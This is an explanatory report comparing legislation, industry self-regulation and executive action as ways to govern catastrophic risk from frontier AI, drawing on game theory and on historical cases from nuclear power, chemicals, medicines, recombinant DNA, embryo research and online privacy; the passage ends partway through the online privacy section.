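# Legislation, industry self-regulation and executive action as ways to govern AI risk

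## What are the three routes, and how does each bind an AI developer?

AI governance is the laws, company promises and official orders that shape how companies build and release artificial intelligence. Efforts to prevent catastrophe focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and on the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Rules for these frontier developers can come from a legislature, from the companies themselves, or from a president or ministry using existing powers.

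The harms in question would be very large. Someone might use a model to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, a model might escape its developer's control, or a system that hospitals or banks depend on might fail badly by accident. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes limiting the first federal standards to cyberattack, biological risk and loss of control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision,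 or a model evading control.

A company that releases a model a month early keeps the extra revenue, but most victims of such an incident, whether a pathogen or a blackout, would never have bought its product or agreed to the risk. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who complains that the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions developers make as they race each other. Lawsuits make the company pay for some of the damage, but it cannot pay more than it is worth.

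### The routes and their common document

Legislation, or statute, is binding law passed by an elected legislature, such as Congress, a state assembly or the European Parliament. Self-regulation means rules that companies set, apply and enforce themselves, alone or through an industry body. It usually takes the form of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep, even if a government asked for them. Executive action is any measure that a president, ministry or agency takes under existing powers. Its best-known American form is the executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Because the order is addressed to agencies, it binds a private company only where existing law lets those agencies tell the company what to do.

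Much of the argument over these routes concerns safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them. A typical framework sets out which capabilities would count as dangerous, what safeguards each would trigger, how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it responds to incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules: six American state bills, the European Union's code for advanced models, a set of company promises from 2024 and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a safety framework, published in some form, along with risk assessment and mitigation. The American bills that became law were the modest ones, close to what the industry already did. So a developer may well write much the same document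 under a statute as under a promise, but the consequences of ignoring it differ.

### Outside testing on each route

The three routes are easier to compare by looking at one requirement, outside testing before release. People with no stake in a model's launch examine it for dangerous abilities while the company can still hold it back. Outsiders do the testing because, as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put it in the European debate, companies should not "grade their own homework".

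On the legislative route, a requirement starts as a clause in a bill, and committees, lobbyists and a governor can all change it before it binds anyone. Requirements for outside evaluation have tended to disappear during this process. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) at first obliged developers to use outside evaluators, but CSIS records that legislators dropped the duty after fierce opposition. California's legislators added such a duty to Senate Bill 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. In both states, a developer need only disclose whether it used outside evaluators.

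Illinois kept more of the requirement. From 2028, a developer of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this duty as the first of its kind in the United States. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted material, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed the Act and its own framework, not whether an upcoming model can help someone make a weapon. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not have to involve any. None of the three state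 laws contains the full requirement.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*; private citizens cannot sue under it. The civil penalty, which a court sets, can reach $1 million the first time a developer breaks the Act and $3 million each time after that. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the Act's revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers, which earn many times that amount. The Act is unusually broad in also penalizing a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, which makes the company's commitments in that framework legally binding.

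Self-regulation involves fewer steps. Staff draft a testing policy, executives or the board approve it, and the company invites outside testers on terms it negotiates with them. If the tests turn out badly, the same executives decide what to do. This process can produce real restraint. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, only to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which include a pledge to withhold models with unacceptable risks. It adds that no authority could have compelled the decision, and that another company might have decided otherwise. A developer can rewrite such a pledge, and if it breaks one, it risks its reputation and perhaps a consumer-protection case if its public claims were deceptive.

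The executive route can move quickly, but the requirement weakened here too. After Mythos, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The administration then shelved a draft when officials and industry raised concerns about innovation, according to the accounting firm EY. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models the scheme covers through classified tests of their cyber ability. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section does not authorise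 any mandatory licence or clearance, so developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule. A later president can also revoke the order with a signature, as happened to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The policy database AGORA now lists that order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

| | Legislation: the Illinois act | Self-regulation: a developer's own framework | Executive action: Order 14409 |
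|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Legislature and governor | The company's executives and board | The president, with agencies filling in details |
| Whom it binds | Large frontier developers operating in the state | The company, for as long as it chooses | Federal agencies; developers only if they opt in |
| Who checks | A yearly independent auditor, a state agency and the attorney general | Company staff and any outsiders they invite | The NSA and other federal agencies |
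| What follows a breach | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Lost trust; perhaps a deception case | Nothing under the order itself |
| How the rule ends | Repeal, a court ruling or federal preemption | The company changes its policy | A president revokes the order |

The rows on checking and breach matter most for accountability as defined by the political scientist Mark Bovens and adopted in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). Under this definition, outsiders must be able to see what a company does, and a competent body must be able to demand reasons and impose consequences. Illinois provides for each of these to some extent, but its penalties are small. A company framework lets outsiders see only what the company allows. Order 14409 gives federal agencies information, but imposing consequences based on it would require some other legal power.

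### Delegation, rulemaking and preemption

A legislature cannot foresee every detail of a fast-changing technology, so it often delegates the power to settle some of them to an agency. When the agency uses this power to write detailed binding rules, the process is called rulemaking, and in the United States the agency usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments first. The delegated power can be small, as in Illinois, where the emergency management agency sets the format of a yearly disclosure statement and collects fees to cover the cost of administering the Act.

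An agency can also decide which companies the law covers. The EU's main threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, but the European AI Office may designate a smaller model as a systemic risk and so bring it under those duties. California considered and then abandoned a weaker procedure, in which the state's attorney general would have reported to the legislature that smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, and legislators would have had to pass a new law before the duties applied. CSIS describes the Californian procedure as much longer, "albeit more democratic". Rules usually adapt faster when an agency can do more alone, but the elected body then decides less.

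Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. A federal statute on frontier models with a broad preemption clause would override state laws on the subject, even if the federal rules were weaker. A discussion draft of June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Beier and MacCarthy favour a narrower version, in which only the federal government would regulate biological and cyber risks, while states would remain in charge of consumer protection and injury claims. Illinois has similarly barred its own cities from regulating frontier models. A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by meeting a federal standard once the state agency designates that standard as equivalent, including on audits.

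### Between the pure types

Real arrangements seldom fit one column of the table. A promise that a company makes because a government asked is a small step away from pure self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out that "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcement. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire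 auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Officials can now name a company that misses a deadline, but they gained no power to fine it.

Companies face more pressure to accept a voluntary review when the government can also restrict their products. In June, ten days after the president signed Order 14409, the government used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reports that this effectively took the models off the market until the company had worked with officials on security. Beier and MacCarthy call it a "kill switch". No published rule makes export controls the penalty for declining a review, but developers deciding whether to accept one know that the government has used them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes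 the order as "voluntary in form", with substantial government machinery behind it. In August the White House declined to publish the review framework, so outsiders could not tell how much choice developers had.

A voluntary government review is different from self-regulation, though people often call it that because companies join by choice. In a voluntary review, officials examine the model, and the company chooses only whether to let them. In self-regulation, companies adopt a standard and they, or a body they set up, judge whether members meet it. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes this distinction and also separates voluntary review from accountability under existing law. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes, so it has a reason to want the term used strictly, but the distinction is sound. Order 14409 set up a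 government review, whereas the September accord calls for self-regulation.

The approach nearest to pure legislation is co-regulation, in which companies write or apply the detailed rules under a legal duty and an authority can punish failure. The EU works partly this way. Its AI Act imposes broad duties on developers of advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice spells out one way to meet them. The Code calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer may ignore the Code and prove compliance by other means, but it cannot opt out of the duties.

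### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House; a White House fact sheet adds eight more in September.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
- **June 2024:** The European Union enacts the AI Act.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **September 2025:** California enacts Senate Bill 53; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act in December.
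- **June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, and the government places export controls on two Anthropic models.
- **July 2026:** Illinois enacts the first American requirement for yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord.
- **December 2026:** The six companies agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December and aim for board reviews by 31 January 2027.

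## When can an industry regulate itself?

The companies that signed the September accord would all suffer if one of them caused a disaster, because customers and legislators would turn against the whole industry. But each also gains by spending a little less on safety than its rivals. An industry can therefore end up with less safety than any of its firms would like, even if nobody running them is reckless.

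### The safety game

Suppose two developers, Firm A and Firm B, each decide whether to spend fully on safety testing or to cut it and release sooner. Each firm's profit depends on both choices. Profits are in arbitrary units, with Firm A's first in each cell.

| | Firm B spends | Firm B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A spends** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Firm A cuts** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If company B spends on safety, company A earns 6 by spending too and 8 by cutting. If B cuts, A earns 2 by spending and 3 by cutting. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and earn 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had spent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other beforehand to spend does not help, because each company still earns more by cutting when the time comes to keep the promise.

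An outside authority can change these payoffs by fining firms that cut. If it catches a cut with probability *p* and fines the firm *F*, cutting costs the firm *pF* on average. Against a rival that spends, cutting then earns 8 − *pF*, which is less than the 6 from spending once *pF* exceeds 2. If the authority catches only one cut in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, more than twice the largest profit in the table. By this measure, the $1 million Illinois penalty looks weak. A developer at the Act's revenue threshold takes in about $42 million a month, so an early release could easily be worth more than the fine, even if the state were certain to impose it.

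Firms that meet again and again can also punish each other. Suppose each firm spends as long as the other has always spent, and cuts for good after the first breach. A firm that cuts today gains 2 once (8 instead of 6) and loses 3 in every later round (3 instead of 6). Let *d* be the weight a firm gives to profit in the next round, so that at *d* = 0.5 a unit of profit next round counts as half a unit now. Restraint pays if

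3*d* + 3*d*² + 3*d*³ + … ≥ 2, which is the same as 3*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2,

and this holds when *d* is at least 0.4. The weight reflects the firm's patience and also its estimate of the chance that there will be a next round. A weight above 0.4 makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it, since two firms that expect each other to cut will still both cut.

This calculation assumes that a firm that cuts will face the same rival in the next round, but a firm that expects to win the race outright doesn't expect to face that rival again. Suppose cutting gives a firm a probability *w* of leaving its rival behind for good and earning 8 in every later round. If it fails, both firms cut from then on and earn 3 each per round. Take a patient firm with *d* = 0.8, twice the threshold, so that all later rounds together count four times as much as the present one. Spending forever is worth 6 + 4 × 6 =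 30. Cutting is worth 8 + 4 × [8*w* + 3(1 − *w*)], or 20 + 20*w*. The firm therefore cuts if it thinks its chance of winning is above 50%. If the winner would earn 20 a round instead of 8, a chance of about 15% is enough.

A firm that is certain of winning cuts corners however much it values the future, because doing so earns it 8 in every round and holding back earns it 6. The likely loser also has little reason to hold back, because it has few future rounds to protect.

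### What makes restraint hold

Restraint is easier when firms can see what their rivals do. If a rival takes two rounds to notice a cut, the firm that made it gains the extra 2 in both rounds, and the weight needed to deter cheating rises from 0.4 to about 0.63. With a three-round delay, it rises to 0.74.

Self-regulation is also easier when an industry has few firms, because they can watch one another and each bears a larger share of any damage to the industry. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) apply the economist Mancur Olson's argument that one or two members of a small group may value a common good enough to contribute more than their share. Their example is DuPont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it gained from improving that reputation even while other firms benefited without contributing.

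That kind of shared reputation gives firms a reason to care about their competitors' conduct. Nash compared American trade associations and found that they imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after a major crisis in the chemical industry, one firm's accident harmed other firms more than before, and that this harm fell again once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself.

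An industry also needs a way to punish firms that cheat. In the game above, a firm can punish a cheat only by cutting its own safety spending, which undermines the standard it is trying to enforce. With more than two firms, this also hurts those that kept their word. Expulsion punishes only the offender, provided that membership is worth something. Without expulsion, Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, expects two problems besides free riding. Poor performers join for the reputation (adverse selection), and members stop trying once they have it (moral hazard).

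A credible threat of law gives firms more to lose if restraint collapses. If regulation would follow when all firms cut corners, leaving each with a payoff of 2 instead of 3, the weight firms must place on future payoffs to sustain restraint would fall from 0.4 to one third. But the threat weakens as the number of firms grows, because new regulation burdens the whole industry and each firm can hope that its own lapse won't trigger it.

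Even when all these conditions hold, firms protect only what they stand to lose. King and Lenox note that a fishing village that overfishes loses its own fish, whereas a chemical company that pollutes mostly loses reputation. Its trade association can respond by cleaning up the industry or by influencing public opinion, and influencing opinion may be cheaper.

### The antitrust limit

Antitrust law can limit an industry's power to expel members. It restricts agreements between competitors because companies that agree on prices or output can exploit their customers. A pact to delay new models, or to shut out a developer that refuses to sign, could look like a cartel even if its members cared only about safety. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the explicit penalties an industry can impose on members that break a collective agreement. Each developer can still publish and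 follow its own standard, but real penalties across the industry will usually require a public authority to impose them or a law that permits them.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power came close to meeting every condition. After the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO evaluates and rates each plant and reports to the company's chief executive in person. A plant's rating affects what it pays the industry's collective insurer. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular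 faults.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits this system with a large part in transforming the industry's safety standards. The title refers to the companies' shared reputation, because an accident at any plant endangered them all. Rees's well over a hundred interviews are better evidence of how INPO worked than of how much safer it made reactors. Its effect on safety is hard to measure, partly because federal regulators were also tightening their own rules after the accident. There is also a lack of outsiders for comparison, since almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at once, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*

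INPO found trouble at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania 27 months before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down, but could not stop the trouble by itself. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a January 1988 letter to the owner's board, which the owner's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO had found clear evidence of decline in December 1984 and told the company's top executives. It returned a year later, called standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant its lowest rating. More visits and private warnings followed, and the rating rose by one grade. Then, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift.

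Austin resigned in February 1988, after INPO's criticism became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). INPO's warnings had more effect once others could act on them. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and add that regulation had also reduced competition between the utilities. A nuclear company cannot operate without the government's permission. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill listed this dependence among the similarities between nuclear and oil companies, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

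### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical makers had a similar motive but weaker tools. In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and related matters that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on plants' emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

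King and Lenox tested the program's results on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions that American plants must report by law, weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. The firms that joined were dirtier for their sector than those that stayed out, as adverse selection would predict. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the calculations they improved more slowly. Members could still point to impressive progress because the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

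Comparing members with non-members can mislead because firms choose whether to join. If companies that find pollution hard to cut are keener to join, members will look worse even when the programme helps them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For instance, if local pressure in New Jersey pushes Dow Chemical towards membership, Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. The method would mislead if the pressure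 in New Jersey also led Dow to install cleaner equipment in Louisiana.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a figure of only 0.66, though even that reduction would save $180 million a year.

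One plausible reason the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its own workers and makes the news, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, who may never trace it to its source. Companies may therefore have followed the advice that also protected them. If so, an AI developer will use an industry code to prevent failures that embarrass it or lose it customers, but will do less about the small chance that it helps a stranger make a weapon.

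The association later required outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant change in accidents after the requirement took effect in 2005. Certification may still have helped, but the result suggests not expecting much from auditors alone. King concluded in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules with outside pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of government regulation.

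### How voluntary schemes perform in general

*Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the British bird conservation charity RSPB, covers 161 voluntary schemes in many sectors, just over a quarter of them British. The RSPB scored each scheme on whether it met its targets, how ambitious they were and how many firms took part. A scheme needs all three to have much effect. In an industry of equal-sized firms, if half promise to cut emissions by 20% and four fifths of those do so, the industry's emissions fall by only 8%.

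Of the 161 schemes, 82% did badly on at least one measure. Among schemes that operated alongside other policies or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% scored at least medium on every measure assessed, compared with 8% of the rest. The RSPB campaigns for environmental regulation, and it acknowledges that it could rarely tell whether a scheme had caused the changes that followed. Governments may also have backed schemes that were likely to succeed anyway. Still, the gap is wide, and the pattern matches the nuclear case. The RSPB advises against voluntary schemes where risks are irreversible or poorly understood, or where nearly every firm must comply.

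### The case for private rules

Hemphill and Longstreet argue in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* (2023) that companies can adopt and revise private rules much faster than governments can change regulations, and that the same rule can apply in many countries at once. A developer that discovers a new way for its models to fail can change its tests without waiting for a vote. But it can also weaken them just as quickly, and Hemphill and Longstreet concede that private rules lack effective enforcement. They also judged that no AI at the time posed a real existential threat, so they needed less from private rules than someone worried about catastrophe would.

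Expertise is a more durable advantage of self-regulation. An inspector who has run a reactor knows where another operator will cut corners, and the people who train frontier models know things about them that a new agency would take years to learn. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the oil industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but also that such oversight could not reduce them as far as possible on its own.

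BP's history suggests why a regulator needs both knowledge of the hazards and an incentive to look for them. The company reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But investigators of the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety while neglecting the hazards that cause disasters. An outside regulator that relied on the injury figures would have missed the danger, and insiders who could have seen it had little incentive to look.

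Private rules can also serve as trials for public ones, as developers' safety frameworks did for the state laws.

### How frontier AI scores

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes | No: about 1,500, of which 160 were members | Mostly |
| Visible conduct | Yes, to INPO and the NRC | Emissions only | Partly |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong after Bhopal | Partly |
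| Power to expel or punish | Through insurers and the NRC | Existed on paper | No |
| Credible threat of law | Strong | Moderate | Partly |
| No firm expects to win outright | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

Of the conditions for self-regulation, frontier AI best meets the need for a small number of firms. Five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the September accord, few enough for their chief executives to meet in person. But none of the signatories is Chinese, so even full compliance would leave Chinese developers outside the agreement.

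Outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale, but they see much less of its training, early tests and use by staff before release. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law made plants report their emissions, and they warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no public record that detailed. The auditors AI companies have agreed to hire may narrow the gap, depending on what they can see and publish.

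AI developers share a reputation, but this is largely untested. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that they have a common interest in preventing an AI version of Three Mile Island because it would damage them all. But the nuclear industry created INPO, and the chemical industry created Responsible Care, only after a disaster. Until AI has one, a developer may hope that customers will see it as the careful one and blame its rivals.

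Frontier AI scores lowest on punishment. No industry body can keep a developer off the market, and the White House announced no penalty for breaking the accord. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Its premiums could then work like INPO's ratings. He doubts that such an insurer will form unless the government makes developers buy the cover.

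The threat of law is stronger than it was in 2023 because of the three state laws and the export controls of June 2026. Broad federal preemption with weak federal rules would remove much of that threat.

Competition is the hardest problem for self-regulation. A nuclear utility gained little by starting a reactor a month before another utility did. Trout describes frontier developers as in an existential race for market share, and some of them may believe that the first company to build a sufficiently capable system will leave the others behind for good. The threat of later retaliation by rivals will not deter a company that expects to be first. Stopping it would take a penalty larger than what it expects to gain, or an authority able to block the release.

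## How were earlier technologies brought under rules?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market, and Britain's fertility regulator can refuse to license an experiment on human embryos. Legislators created both powers years after the technology appeared. Some other technologies never got such a law. American genetic engineering has been governed since 1976 largely by rules attached to government grants, and Congress did not pass a general online privacy law when regulators asked for one in 2000.

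### American medicines, 1906 to 1962

Legislation came first for medicines. In 1900 anyone in the United States could sell a remedy without disclosing its ingredients, and many remedies contained alcohol, opium or cocaine. Harvey Wiley, the government's chief chemist, campaigned for a federal law, and in 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams exposed the trade in *Collier's* magazine. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in June 1906. It banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines and made sellers declare certain dangerous ingredients, but it did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it.

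A stronger bill reached the Senate in June 1933 and stayed in Congress for five years while manufacturers fought it. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the flavour but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Inspectors could seize the product only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the inspectors would have had no legal grounds to seize it. In June 1938 President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

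The next reform also began before the disaster that got it passed. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug prices in December 1959, but by mid-1962 his colleagues had greatly weakened his bill. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, had caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children worldwide. It never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. The *Washington Post* reported this in July 1962, and in October President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve it. Under the 1938 act, an application had taken effect automatically unless the agency objected in time.

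Thalidomide was unsafe, and existing law had largely kept the drug off the American market. Much of what Congress passed in response dealt with whether drugs worked, because the bill it was already considering covered that.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

Scientists themselves took the first step towards regulating recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards. One fear was that a common gut bacterium carrying cancer genes might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that looked riskier.

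The agreement alarmed people the scientists had hoped to reassure. Time's 1977 report *Doomsday* describes the scare headlines that followed and the hearings that Senator Edward Kennedy opened two months later. Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private", according to *Germ line gene editing*. He and two Republicans proposed a commission to study such breakthroughs, but the bill failed to pass the Senate in 1975.

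Executive action came next, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar approach on 23 June 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its grants. Johnson (1982) told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies that paid for recombinant DNA research had also adopted the guidelines, and that most companies had decided to comply voluntarily.

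On the same day, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed City Hall for a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted a ban. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5 to 4 two weeks later for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous classes of experiment, and later extended it by three months. The council also asked for a citizens' review board. The Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected a board of advocates and opponents because he thought it would create antagonism, and appointed residents instead.

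The board included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. In December they agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some local additions. The council put their recommendations into law in February 1977. Even Vellucci voted for the ordinance, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported. The NIH guidelines had bound only grant-holders, but the ordinance covered everyone doing the research in the city. It also required laboratories to train staff and submit a safety manual to a new city committee.

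A federal law seemed sure to follow, and in 1977 Time called it "impending." Hardly anyone disputed that the NIH guidelines should be the safety standard, but legislators disagreed about who should enforce them and whether cities could set stricter rules. Kennedy's Senate bill would have allowed this, while the House bill would have overridden local rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that House members asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a version of the legislation.

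Meanwhile, several of the scientists who had first raised the alarm concluded in 1977 that they had greatly overstated the danger, and 137 people at a research conference that June signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* in Reason, a magazine that was hostile to regulation. In Congress, some members wanted penalties, some trusted scientists and others would have left the matter to local government, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. None of the 1977 or 1978 bills became law. In December 1978 the government agreed on revised guidelines, as Fredrickson, the director of the NIH at the time, recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

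### Embryo research in Britain, 1978 to 1990

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in July 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Two years later the committee recommended a statutory authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research. It also recommended that researchers be barred from keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days.

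Parliament came close to passing a much harsher law. Enoch Powell's Unborn Child (Protection) Bill would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient. It passed its second reading in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66 but later ran out of parliamentary time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had already accepted that their field needed regulation and were setting up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, according to Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here?*. The council funded the authority from its own government grant, a minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1985). The authority applied rules like those the committee had proposed, but they had no legal force. In 1989 it renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority.

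In 1987 British ministers published plans for a law that would let MPs choose between licensing embryo research and banning it. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* called this "a neat sidestep" and estimated from earlier votes that four in five MPs would give the embryo full human rights. But in April 1990 the Commons backed research by 364 to 193, with most MPs free of party instructions. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* created a permanent authority, which began licensing in 1991.

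MPs' opinions shifted less than the two votes suggest, because fewer than half of MPs voted on Powell's bill and its supporters had more reason to turn up. Even so, scientists and patients had spent five years explaining the research to MPs, and the voluntary authority had shown that licensing could work. In June 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics credited the resulting law's longevity to the ethical groundwork of the Warnock report, while urging ministers to update the law.

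### Online privacy, 1998 to 2002

When American companies began collecting personal data through websites in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, encouraged them to regulate themselves. It surveyed websites in 1998 and found that only 14% told visitors anything about how they used personal data. Congress passed a law that October to protect the data of children under 13, but let companies regulate themselves in handling everyone else's data. In 1999 the FTC advised against broader legislation for the time being.

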